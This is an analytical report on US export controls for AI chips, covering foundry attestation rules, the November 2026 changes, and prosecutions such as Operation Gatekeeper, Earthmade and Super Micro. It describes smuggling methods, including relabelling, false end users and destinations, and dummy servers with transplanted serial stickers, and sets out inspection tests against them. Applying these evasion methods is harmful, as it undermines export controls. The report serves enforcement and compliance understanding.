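For the single 200 mm² die, ASE can sign the attestation and TSMC can ship without treating the product as an AI chip. If the customer asks ASE to put two of those dies in one package, the transistor count doubles and ASE can no longer sign. TSMC couldn't tell this from its wafers, because the dies themselves are unchanged. If the customer uses a packaging plant that is not on the list, TSMC can't rely on that plant's attestation, and the chip is still presumed to be restricted.

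A chip can fail the test without being powerful. A large network processor, for example, could have more than 30 billion transistors but a low TPP. The foundry could rely on the data sheet only if the chip's designer had approved or authorised status. Otherwise, it would have to treat the chip as restricted.

The opposite error, in which a restricted chip passes, is more serious. BIS thought it very unlikely that a package below the transistor limit would be an advanced AI chip, but a simple calculation suggests that one could be. If Nvidia cut an H100 into fifths, each piece would have an area of about 163 square millimetres and a TPP of about 3,170. Even at 170 million transistors per square millimetre, a high estimate for that process, each piece would have under 28 billion transistors and would pass. Yet its performance density would match the whole chip's, so it would clearly fall within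 3A090.a. The attestation removes only the presumption, so the chip would still be restricted, and a plant that knew its performance would still have to follow the licence rules. But a plant that had only counted transistors would have no particular reason to check the chip's performance.

### What changed in November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 made two changes for foundries and packaging plants, and they affect different firms.

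The first stops designers in certain countries from using a chip's transistor count to overcome the presumption. The National Law Review (2026) lists these countries as Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus the five countries that the same rule added to the licensing list, including Singapore and Malaysia. A designer is affected if it is located in one of these countries or if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one, so foundries have to check both. These designers now generally need approved or authorised status, however few transistors their chips have.

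For Chinese designers this comes close to a general licence requirement for advanced manufacturing. In May 2025 Xiaomi presented a 3-nanometre phone processor with 19 billion transistors. Under the January 2025 rule, a chip of that size could escape the presumption if TSMC or an approved packaging plant confirmed its transistor count. Now the count doesn't help, and a company headquartered in China can't be approved or authorised. In its summary of the rule, BIS says the purpose is to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced chip factories elsewhere, a wider aim than keeping AI processors from Huawei.

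The second change concerns chips that really are 3A090.a chips. The January 2025 rule had relied on the AI Diffusion Rule to require a licence for them worldwide. After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, a foundry could apparently ship an unvetted designer's AI chip to many countries without a licence, even if everyone agreed it was a 3A090.a chip. Since 19 November 2026, foundries and packaging plants have needed a licence to ship such a chip anywhere, unless the designer is approved or authorised.

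Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for some designers, notably those in Israel. Israel is in neither Group A:1 nor Group A:5, so a designer headquartered there cannot become authorised and needs full approval. Many of the country's chip engineers work for Nvidia, Intel or Apple, whose American parents are approved, so the burden falls mainly on independent companies. Israel is also in Group D:4, so Israeli designers of smaller chips may have lost the transistor-count route.

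An Israeli start-up might design a data-centre chip that TSMC makes, a plant in Taiwan packages and a German company buys. Before 19 November 2026, none of these shipments would normally have needed a US licence. Now TSMC needs one to send the dies to the packaging plant, even if it is nearby. To apply for approval, the start-up must describe its ownership, list its advanced chips with their technical data and agree to visits by US officials. It gets no provisional status while officials decide. Foundries allocate capacity months ahead, so a lawful firm could lose its production slot or its German customer before it gets an answer.

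The change also affects South Korea as a supplier. In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, 이 (2026) describes the approved-plant route as a fast track that chipmakers had used to process orders from designers in third countries. 이 expects its reduction to hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms. Six of the 24 companies on the original packaging list are Korean. They keep their approved status, but it is less useful because their attestation no longer helps a customer from Singapore or Malaysia. According to the article, the US aims to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies abroad.

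### A deadline for designers in allied countries

Authorised status was meant to be temporary for designers in Taiwan, Japan or Germany. Under the January 2025 rule, from 14 April 2026 a designer would have needed to have applied for approval to keep the status, and would then have kept it for only 180 days from the application. A few days before the change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline from 13 April to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and the agency more time to process applications.

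The wording leaves some doubt about when the 180 days begin. The notice's summary suggests that applicants keep their status for 180 days after 31 December, but the regulation counts from the day of the application. Under the regulation's count, a firm that applied on 1 May 2026 would use up its 180 days by the end of October. If officials had still not decided its case, it would lose its status at the end of the year, while one that applied on 31 December would keep its status until 29 June 2027. BIS could remove this disadvantage for early applicants with a short correction.

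BIS assumed in its paperwork estimates that the extension would bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. These numbers are small for the world's chip design industry and suggest that the approved list will probably remain selective.

### Few plants, many customers

There is a strong case for putting the check at the packaging plant. Only a handful of foundries can make these chips, and a few dozen companies package most of them, whereas servers pass through thousands of resellers. A packaging plant has equipment that officials can inspect, production records that are hard to rewrite and an approved status that it can lose. It also certifies something physical that it can measure itself, and in that respect its certificate is much better evidence than an end-user statement.

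The rule would also have worked in the case that prompted it. Sophgo is headquartered in China, so TSMC could not have relied on its data sheet, and the die, with about 41 billion transistors, would have exceeded the rule's transistor limit. TSMC would therefore have needed a licence, regardless of what Sophgo had declared or whether TSMC believed it.

The rule would work less well if the same order came through a front company in Taiwan. Suppose a Chinese firm pays a Taiwanese businessman to set up a design company in his own name. The company has its headquarters in Taiwan and the register shows no parent company, so on paper it qualifies as authorised if it agrees to the reporting. Its data sheet can then clear its own chips. BIS wrote the rule because a customer's word was not enough, but the rule still accepts that word from any designer that has a suitable address and agrees to report.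 The reporting form would catch a careless front company, but could miss one that has bought a website and a local telephone number to look legitimate.

Officials get a second chance when they read the quarterly reports, where they might notice a young company ordering a hundred thousand large dies. But the foundry has up to 30 days after each three-month period to report, so BIS could learn in late August of dies that left the factory in early May. The move to full approval deals with the problem better, because officials then examine the owners before the status becomes permanent. Even so, the regulation as worded appears to let a new applicant act as an authorised designer for its first 180 days, and a foundry can finish a batch of wafers in about half that time.

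Lists of trusted plants also have limits. In November 2024 BIS fined GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, $500,000 for 74 shipments of wafers worth $17.1 million to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese packaging company on the Entity List. GlobalFoundries had reported the shipments and blamed a data-entry error that kept its system from flagging SJ Semiconductor, which was packaging the wafers for a GlobalFoundries customer. Ten weeks later GlobalFoundries was on the list of approved packaging companies. That is defensible, since a company that reports its own violations is arguably safer than one that has never checked for them. But the rule depends on foundries correctly identifying who will package their wafers, and GlobalFoundries had made an honest mistake in doing so.

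### Enforcement since January 2025

BIS paired the foundry rule with sanctions on individual companies, adding Sophgo and 15 other organisations to the Entity List in the same month. Fourteen of the 16 were in China and two were in Singapore. The South China Morning Post reported in January 2025 that TSMC had dropped PowerAIR, a Singapore company, over a possible breach of the export controls. If the report is right, TSMC had found a suspicious customer outside China before the new rule took effect. Singapore is also one of the five countries whose designers lost the transistor-count route in 2026.

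The possible penalty for TSMC is much larger than the one GlobalFoundries paid. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation into the Sophgo dies. The law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so the maximum depends on how many dies officials can connect to Huawei. TSMC said that it was cooperating. The threat of such a fine gives foundries a reason to turn away doubtful orders, and probably some lawful ones from small designers whose business isn't worth the risk.

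It is harder to tell how often the presumption itself has stopped a diversion. BIS predicted 375 additional licence applications a year when it issued the rule, but the foundries' reports are confidential, and there is no public record when a foundry quietly refuses an order. The best available evidence is that BIS stopped accepting transistor counts for designers from Singapore and Malaysia less than 18 months after the first reports were due. This suggests that BIS no longer believed a plant's honest count was enough when it could not be sure who had placed the order.

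## Relabelled chips and false export papers: Operation Gatekeeper and two similar cases

A front company can deceive a server seller much as it can deceive a foundry, and Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman in Texas, has admitted doing so. He and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the Justice Department's December 2025 announcement of Operation Gatekeeper. The department also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Both men have pleaded not guilty, and the allegations about their part in the scheme are unproven.

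Several easily confused sums in the case are close to $50 million. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China, and the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that Hao Global ordered $160.8 million worth of chips and paid $53 million, and that prosecutors think about $50 million worth, or about a third of the orders, reached China. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that Nicholas Ganjei, the US Attorney in Houston, said investigators had kept roughly $100 million more from going overseas.

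### Hao Global's orders from Lenovo

Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, when he began working from a vacant office suite and buying chips from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, describes the purchases, drawing on his plea agreement. Hao Global first bought 60 H100 baseboards, the eight-chip boards that go into servers, for $10.8 million, or about $22,500 a chip. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen.

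Hsu's answer removed China as an issue in the sale, because a sale inside the United States needs no export licence. He also acknowledged in writing that the goods had to stay in the country unless the government licensed their export. In November 2024 he travelled to North Carolina to inspect the boards and then sent shipping papers describing them as "Computer Servers". The description was false but close to the truth, which probably made it more believable. A courier flew the boards to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

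The second order was for a Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, which wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards, worth $55.6 million and carrying 2,400 chips. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. Exporting the chips to Thailand did not require a licence at that date. BIS officers stopped the first 32 boards in Atlanta on 24 February.

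Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part. The company told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, asks whether Lenovo should have checked more carefully, and it probably should have. Hao Global had been dormant for ten years and was placing orders worth nine figures, and anyone visiting its office would have found that nobody worked there.

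Better checks can work, at least by a seller's own account. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports Nvidia's statement that the would-be smugglers in a separate case, involving a Thai company, failed its due diligence and received no chips from it. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) advises companies to identify the end user even when the customer is American, and to consider asking for a certificate. Hsu would presumably have signed one, given the other assurances he put in writing. Identifying the end user is more useful than asking for a certificate, provided that the seller does some of the checking itself.

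### The SANDKYAN labels

After the seizure in Atlanta, Hsu sent his purchases through warehouses around New York. The fullest account of what happened there is *Criminal Complaint* (2025), BIS special agent Christopher O'Neill's sworn statement against Gong, the owner of a small technology company in Brooklyn. O'Neill alleges that Gong hired men known as "engineers", supposedly to test and inspect the goods, and told them to cover Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, SANDKYAN.

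Gong allegedly organised the work in a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". Another member asked for the measurements of a chip so that one new label would cover the barcode and another the Nvidia trademark. The workers also labelled the cartons with new serial numbers and the description "Adapter Group", and covered the anti-tampering tape. A message of 8 May gave the wording for a label as "MADE IN CHINA", but the cartons that agents saw five days later were marked "Made in Taiwan".

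The false description then went into government records. An exporter must file an electronic declaration for any shipment that is worth $2,500 or more or that needs a licence. From 12 March 2025, a New York shipping company filed declarations for "adapter" goods going to Canada. It entered "no license required" and left the ECCN blank. A blank would look normal for real adapters, since most ordinary goods have no specific code on the control list. The filings named a Colorado company as the exporter. Its address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it. O'Neill believes that one shipment of 23 "Sandkyan" pieces, invoiced to the Hong Kong logistics company, consisted of Nvidia chips.

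Relabelling a chip doesn't change its legal status, but it makes the chip harder to identify. When BIS listed what it had taken from a New Jersey warehouse, it could not give the model or part number of 23 Nvidia baseboards because somebody had altered the labels. The agents had the boards in front of them and knew who had made them, whereas a customs officer with a few minutes and a declaration describing the goods as adapters would have had much less information.

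### A million dollars and a cover story

On 10 May 2025 a representative of the logistics company using the New Jersey warehouse told agents that pallets of chips were waiting there. Two days later a Mandarin-speaking undercover agent went in and asked a worker why he was changing labels. The man replied that it was for "export purposes" and that they had better not discuss the problems. BIS removed the goods the next day.

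The owners thought the undercover agent had stolen the goods. Tyler Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), another BIS agent's sworn statement, this time against Yuan, describes what they did next. A man working with the smugglers offered the undercover agent $1 million for the goods if his side could inspect them first. Yuan, who ran a data centre services company in Virginia with a parent company in Beijing, allegedly supplied the inspectors. A member of the group chat asked him to make sure they didn't mention where the goods were going or any connection with China, and Yuan answered "Alright". On 27 May six inspectors opened every box and checked its contents against photographs of the Nvidia and SANDKYAN labels. The money arrived that day in a bank account the government had set up. The next morning three lorries came to collect the goods, and BIS arrived too.

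BIS then asked for documents, and the group discussed creating them. One draft gave the end user as "USA" and the purpose as backup for large scientific simulations. Another gave the uses as electric vehicles, education and healthcare. A planning document described a Colorado company in the proposed chain of sales as a shell that would not survive close scrutiny, and included a suggestion to build it a simple website. It also listed contracts, purchase orders and invoices to be filled in once the group had settled on a version of events. Yuan allegedly took part in these discussions, though he warned that the dates on the documents did not fit and that the manipulation would be obvious.

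The paperwork for a smaller shipment changed within three days. In late May a cooperating employee of Yuan's company told investigators that Nvidia chips were in its Virginia office. Agents followed the goods to a warehouse in New Jersey that handled only imports. On 3 June the packing slip named a buyer in Germany, and the labels described the contents as "Contactor controllers". By 6 June, after the agents' visit, the chips were booked to a company in Taipei, a Massachusetts retailer of Nvidia chips was listed as the shipper, and the goods were described as "PCIE Modules", a general term for plug-in computer parts. A Singapore company had signed the end-user certificates. BIS detained the shipment and found 85 A100s, an older Nvidia AI chip, worth about $663,000.

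### What each false statement was for

Hsu's plea covers the first false statement in the table and the false shipping papers he used for his own exports. The details in the other rows come from the complaints against Gong and Yuan.

| False statement | Check it was meant to satisfy | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The end user is an American company, or a Thai one | Lenovo's check of the buyer's identity | Payments from Chinese companies; shipping records to Hong Kong |
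| The goods are adapters or contactor controllers | Inspection of the cartons and their description by freight handlers and customs | Agents opened the boxes |
| No licence required, with no ECCN given | The classification in the export declaration | The chips' real codes, such as 3A090.a and 4A090.a |
| The destination is Canada, Germany or Taiwan | The licence requirement for China | An invoice to Hong Kong; a German company that an alleged conspirator had registered in China |
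| The goods were for use in the United States | BIS's questions after the seizure | Messages in which the group discussed what to write |

If Canada had really been the final destination, the chips would normally have needed no licence, even if correctly described. The false destination therefore made a licence seem unnecessary, and the false description kept anyone from asking why a company in a shared office was sending AI chips to Toronto. When the smugglers asked Yuan's employee to replace the labels on the 85 chips, Yuan was allegedly willing to have the Nvidia labels removed but did not want false ones put on, because he thought they would look suspicious.

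### Where the Houston cases stand

Hsu faces up to 10 years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. He is a naturalised citizen, and his plea agreement warns that he could lose his citizenship and be deported, according to CyberScoop. Hao Global faces probation and a fine of up to twice its gross gain. If convicted, Gong faces up to 10 years and Yuan up to 20. Maximum terms can be a poor guide to actual sentences. In June 2026 a California court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

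The trial of Gong and Yuan was due to begin on 15 June 2026, but a ruling that month put the prosecution at risk. On the day the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump had said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. The defence argued that records of his discussions might help prove a defendant innocent. Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to give the defence unpublished White House papers on the policy, and had indicated that he would dismiss the case if they did not, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). The order did not exclude any of the prosecution's evidence.

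Hoyt reversed himself on the evening of 15 June, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported, and postponed the trial without setting a new date. Prosecutors have a good legal answer. The chips needed a licence in early 2025, nobody applied for one, and a more lenient policy announced months later can't replace it. Liz Cannon, a former supervisor of export control cases at the Justice Department, suggested having a Commerce Department licensing officer testify to this. But she also thought the defence might keep arguing that the president directs the Justice Department so closely that his papers belong to the prosecution's file. If another judge agrees, prosecutors could face similar demands whenever a president relaxes a control while a case is pending. Jurors may also wonder how dangerous the H200 can be if the government now permits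 its sale.

### The property company in Tampa

In November 2025 federal agents arrested four people over a smaller scheme that allegedly used a Florida company called Janford Realtor. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that its owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, used it to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand, with false contracts and destinations. Brian Raymond, who owned an electronics company in Alabama, allegedly supplied chips. The fourth defendant, Jing Chen, was in Florida on a student visa. All four are charged with conspiracy, smuggling and breaking the export control law, and Ho and Raymond are also charged with money laundering.

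A property company buying AI chips is a clear red flag, because the product doesn't fit the customer's business. But a red flag only helps if the seller is willing to notice it, and the indictment alleges that a supplier was part of the conspiracy. Raymond's electronics company would have looked like a far more plausible customer to anyone further up the chain. A supplier that checks only its direct buyer can therefore miss a scheme that would be obvious from the next sale.

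According to the indictment, 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators then stopped two more exports: ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s, and 50 H200s. The conspirators allegedly received $3.89 million from China. As with Hao Global, the first exports succeeded and investigators caught later ones. A smuggler who stopped after one successful shipment would leave investigators with much less evidence.

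### Earthmade and the false destination

The largest of the three cases by value did not involve an invented brand. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer in the Los Angeles area, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. The buyers allegedly included the Chinese government. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports from the indictment that Lui and others gave manufacturers papers naming customers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then used freight forwarders to send the servers on. Lui faces one count each of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* cites the Justice Department for a possible sentence of up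 to 20 years, while NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* gives it as more than 20. Prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail as a flight risk.

In one purchase, Lui allegedly paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100s, or $281,000 each. The packing list showed a shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say that soon afterwards one of Lui's associates emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China.

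A licence requirement based on destination depends on a statement about where the goods will end up. Suppose that in 2024 an exporter shipped an H100 server to an ordinary company in Malaysia, which required no licence, and gave the correct description, ECCN, price and delivery address. An officer who opened the box in Los Angeles would have found what the papers described. If the exporter lied only about the server staying in Malaysia, no inspection before departure could have disproved it. By the time anyone could, the server had left the United States and might already have been moved on from Malaysia to a third country.

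SANDKYAN labels are easier to disprove than a false destination, because an agent who knows what an Nvidia board looks like only has to open the box. In the Super Micro case, workers allegedly moved real serial numbers onto dummy servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, but an inspector can still examine the dummies. If the paperwork describes the goods correctly and only the destination is false, examining them at the US port won't reveal the deception.

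The November 2026 rule closed part of this gap. It would have covered Lui's alleged declarations and Hsu's Thai customer, but Hsu's American end user would still have needed no licence. The rule also added no general licence requirement for Canada, Germany or Taiwan, the other destinations named in the Houston papers. A smuggler can still choose any country without such a requirement, though each extra stop costs money and involves more people.

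### How investigators found out

Agents learned of the New Jersey relabelling from informants. The Wire China could not establish who first alerted them, but the logistics company's representative told them about the pallets and the planned "inspection", and gave them photographs and delivery orders. A cooperating employee led them to the 85 A100s. Opening the boxes confirmed what the goods were, and bank records and messages helped to connect the goods with the buyers.

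Agents did not search for the shipping company's "adapter" export declarations until May 2025, although the company had been filing them for two months and they were already in a government database. The declarations listed an air freight facility near Toronto airport as the ultimate destination, and a freight forwarder listed as the destination is a standard red flag. The exporter also had no business that agents could find. A computer could have flagged that combination in March, but it would probably have flagged many honest exporters too, and BIS would have needed people to check them. The Wire China reports that the agency has been losing staff steadily since the start of 2025.

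Bank records matter more where the goods showed no sign of diversion. Prosecutors say Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia. Such companies normally earn money by carrying other people's servers, so payments of that size should have raised the question of who was really buying. But the manufacturer would have seen only the payment it received from Earthmade. Investigators can obtain records of the earlier transfers once they have a suspect, and here the charges came about two years after the shipments.

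Grunewald supports a bill in Congress that would reward people who report export violations. He notes that the person who reported the New Jersey goods had nothing to gain. Rewards would probably work best against schemes like the warehouse one, where 20 to 30 people belonged to the group chat and a worker with no stake in the profits knew from online videos that such chips couldn't go to China. Schemes that declare a false destination need fewer accomplices in the United States, and the people who see the servers leave for China are mostly abroad.

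## The Super Micro case: dummy servers and swapped serial numbers

Sellers and officials who doubt a declared destination can visit it to look for the goods. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan allege that three people connected with Super Micro, the Californian server assembler, prepared for such visits by filling warehouses in Southeast Asia with fake servers. The indictment, made public on 19 March 2026, charges Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member who ran business development, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, so the claims against them remain allegations.

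### The alleged route

Prosecutors describe the route in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives of a Southeast Asian company, called "Company-1" in the court papers, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to send them there.

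A US-assembled server is of US origin, so the EAR apply to it without the foreign direct product rule. But the sale to Company-1 may well not have needed a licence. Tom's Hardware reports that Company-1 was Thai and that the servers went on to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, which denies receiving them. Thailand was not yet on the licensing list, so the legality of the sale depended on whether Company-1 was really the end user.

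Super Micro had to approve each allocation of servers internally, and the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly wrote false records to get the orders approved. One of the people allegedly helping the customer deceive Super Micro's compliance team sat on the company's board, whereas Lenovo, in the Houston case, had to assess false statements from a stranger.

### $2.5 billion sold, $510 million diverted

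News reports often treat the total value of Company-1's purchases as the value of the servers diverted. For instance, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) describes a $2.5 billion scheme to divert servers, but $2.5 billion is the approximate value of everything Company-1 bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have not claimed that all of it reached China, or that Super Micro assembled all of it in the United States.

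The second figure, at least $510 million, covers US-assembled servers that prosecutors say went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. For the whole period, they say only that "massive quantities" were diverted, so by their account the total is somewhere between the two figures. At the $281,000 that Greg Lui allegedly paid for an H100 server, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers containing 14,500 chips. The real number was probably lower, because some of the servers contained the newer, more expensive B200.

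The rush may have been an attempt to beat new export restrictions. Gerut (2026) reports messages from the indictment in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*. Liaw texted a Company-1 executive about restrictions due in May 2025: "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A few days later he promised to ship 512 B200s, enough for 64 eight-chip servers, by February. Gerut attributes the restrictions to the Trump administration, but the deadline fits the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for Company-1's country too and so closed the route.

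Rushing an order before a new rule takes effect is legal, and many honest sellers did it that spring. The message is incriminating only if Liaw knew where the servers were going.

### The company's own audits

Gerut reports that Company-1 was already Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer in the 2024 fiscal year, accounting for $99.7 million in revenue. That year ended in June 2024, so at least $2.4 billion of the sales came in the following 18 months. The compliance team noticed, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped Company-1 control the auditors' access and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the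 servers it was buying.

For the first audit, in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for Super Micro to send a "friendly" auditor from its own staff. For a stricter audit in August 2025, Sun and Chang allegedly set up dummies, non-working copies of Super Micro's servers, in Company-1's warehouses. Sun expected to need about 100 people, with forklift drivers, meals and a shuttle bus to the hotel. The compliance employee who was supposed to inspect the servers was allegedly elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense. Sun sent him photographs and videos of the display, according to the television station KEYT.

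Sun then texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. This isn't an independent count, because Sun allegedly staged the display. Gerut writes of hundreds of dummies for this audit, while the U.S. Attorney's Office refers to thousands in all.

Even if the auditor had walked down every aisle, a count would have shown only how many objects looked like Super Micro servers. At an assumed $1,000 each, 2,107 dummies would cost about $2 million, while the same number of H100 servers would cost $592 million at Lui's alleged price.

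The auditor could have learned more by comparing the count with the sales records. For 2,107 units to account for all $2.5 billion, each would have had to cost nearly $1.2 million, about four times Lui's price. Some of that money may have been for servers that Super Micro sold after the audit or that Company-1 said it kept elsewhere, so the gap alone proves nothing. But it would have given the auditor a reason to ask for a list of every server and its location. The warehouses were also suspicious. AI servers lose value even when idle, so a company that buys them for its own use normally wants them running.

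David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, told Fortune (2026) that the compliance department had apparently failed to detect a whole fake company and a "Potemkin warehouse". This is a little unfair, since the department had been suspicious enough to put shipments on hold. The larger failure was that people who profited from the sales could allegedly lift the holds and influence the choice of auditor. An assembler can fix much of this without new technology by letting only the compliance department release a hold and having an outside firm choose the auditors.

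In 2006 Super Micro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai, and it paid about $455,000 in penalties to three government departments. By then it had set up an export control programme. Prosecutors did not charge Liaw or the other founders in that case.

Corporate checks seem to work better against outsiders. In *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026), Gerut describes a separate case in which three people allegedly faked end-user certificates for buyers in Thailand. Their forged papers were allegedly much like Company-1's, but the three had nobody inside the seller to vouch for them. In October 2023 one of them ordered 750 servers for $170 million, and 600 of the servers allegedly contained chips that needed an export licence for China. Another company's compliance controls stopped the purchase,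 and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed.

### The Commerce Department's visit

In December 2025 BIS sent an officer to carry out a post-shipment verification, an end-use check on goods already delivered. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared by taking some of the August dummies out of their boxes, using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and the boxes, and then repacking the dummies in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded them. During the visit Sun allegedly called himself "Michael", said he worked for Company-1's law firm, and answered the officer's questions.

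The U.S. Attorney's Office doesn't say where the stickers came from. If they were originals, as Tom's Hardware reports, somebody must have removed them before the real machines left for China, or kept the outer boxes. The two men probably had to change the stickers because the BIS officer was coming to check particular shipments, whose serial numbers would be in the file.

Comparing the serial numbers on stickers with those on file only tests whether the host knows the right numbers. Company-1 knew them because it had received the servers. Labels that tear or show a warning pattern when peeled cost a few cents each and would have defeated the hair-dryer method, but a smuggler with a list of the numbers can print new labels.

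Prosecutors describe the display as an attempt to pass the inspection, and have not said publicly whether it fooled the officer. The indictment followed about three months later, with stills from the warehouse cameras among the evidence. Footage of a man swapping labels may be more useful to prosecutors than proof that a server is missing, because it helps to show intent.

### What an inspector can establish

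A sticker identifies only the surface it is stuck to. An inspector who concludes from it that eight H100s are in the building is also assuming that the sticker belongs to that case, that the original board is still inside, and that the chips on the board work. A stronger inspection would test each of these assumptions.

| Check | What it can establish | How a smuggler could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
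| Count the boxes | How many boxes of the right kind are in the building | Fill them with dummies |
| Read the stickers | Whether they match the seller's list | Move the stickers or print new ones |
| Open the case | Whether the parts look right | Put broken or cheaper parts under the heat sinks |
| Read the serial numbers stored in the chips | Which chips the machine reports | Add a small computer that returns false numbers |
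| Measure the power draw | Whether the machine uses as much electricity as an AI server | Put a heater inside |
| Run a supervised workload | Whether powerful chips are doing the work | Send the work over a network to chips elsewhere |

Nvidia stores a serial number electronically in its data-centre products, and its standard monitoring software can display it. Swapping the printed labels doesn't change that number, but the inspector has to trust the machine that displays it. The H100 allows a stronger check because Nvidia gives each chip its own secret cryptographic key during manufacture, which the chip can use to sign a reply to a random number. If the inspector supplies the random number and checks the signature against Nvidia's certificate, a computer without the chip can't fake the reply. It could still forward the random number over the internet to the real chip in China, so the inspector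 should disconnect the server from every network first.

A repair request can also expose a diversion if the manufacturer has recorded which chips went into which server. For example, a request from Shenzhen to repair a chip sold to Thailand would suggest that the chip had been diverted. Nvidia told Gerut that it gives diverted systems no service or support, which makes diversion "a recipe for failure". The lack of support doesn't seem to have deterred the buyers who allegedly took at least $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks.

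Checking power use is a cruder test, but it works well for a whole building. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 2,107 such machines at full load would need about 21.5 megawatts. A data centre running them would need a grid connection large enough to supply that power, and its electricity bills would reflect the usage. An auditor could have asked the electricity company and the landlord about the premises named in Company-1's leases, without relying on anything Company-1 had written.

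For the workload test, the inspector gives the server two large tables of random numbers, A and B, and asks for their product, C. With 16,384 rows and columns in each table, one multiplication takes about 8.8 trillion operations. Eight H100s have a combined rated speed of nearly 8,000 trillion operations a second, several times what the server's ordinary processors could manage. The inspector repeats the task for ten minutes and times it. To check that C is correct, she doesn't need an AI chip of her own. She picks a random column of numbers, r, and tests whether

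A × (B × r) = C × r,

apart from small rounding differences. This takes about 5,500 times less work than the original multiplication, so a laptop can do it. A wrong table would almost certainly fail. Because the inspector chooses the numbers on the spot, nobody can prepare the answers, and with the network disconnected nobody can send the work elsewhere.

### How many servers to test, and at what cost

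An inspector doesn't have to switch on 2,107 servers. If a share *f* of a large stock is fake and she tests *n* servers chosen at random, the chance that she misses every fake is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If every server in the warehouse is a dummy, as prosecutors describe the August display, an inspector needs to test only one to find a fake. If one in ten is fake, she needs to test 29 for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and if one in a hundred is fake, she needs to test about 300. She has to choose the servers herself, because a host who expects a test will keep a few working machines near the door.

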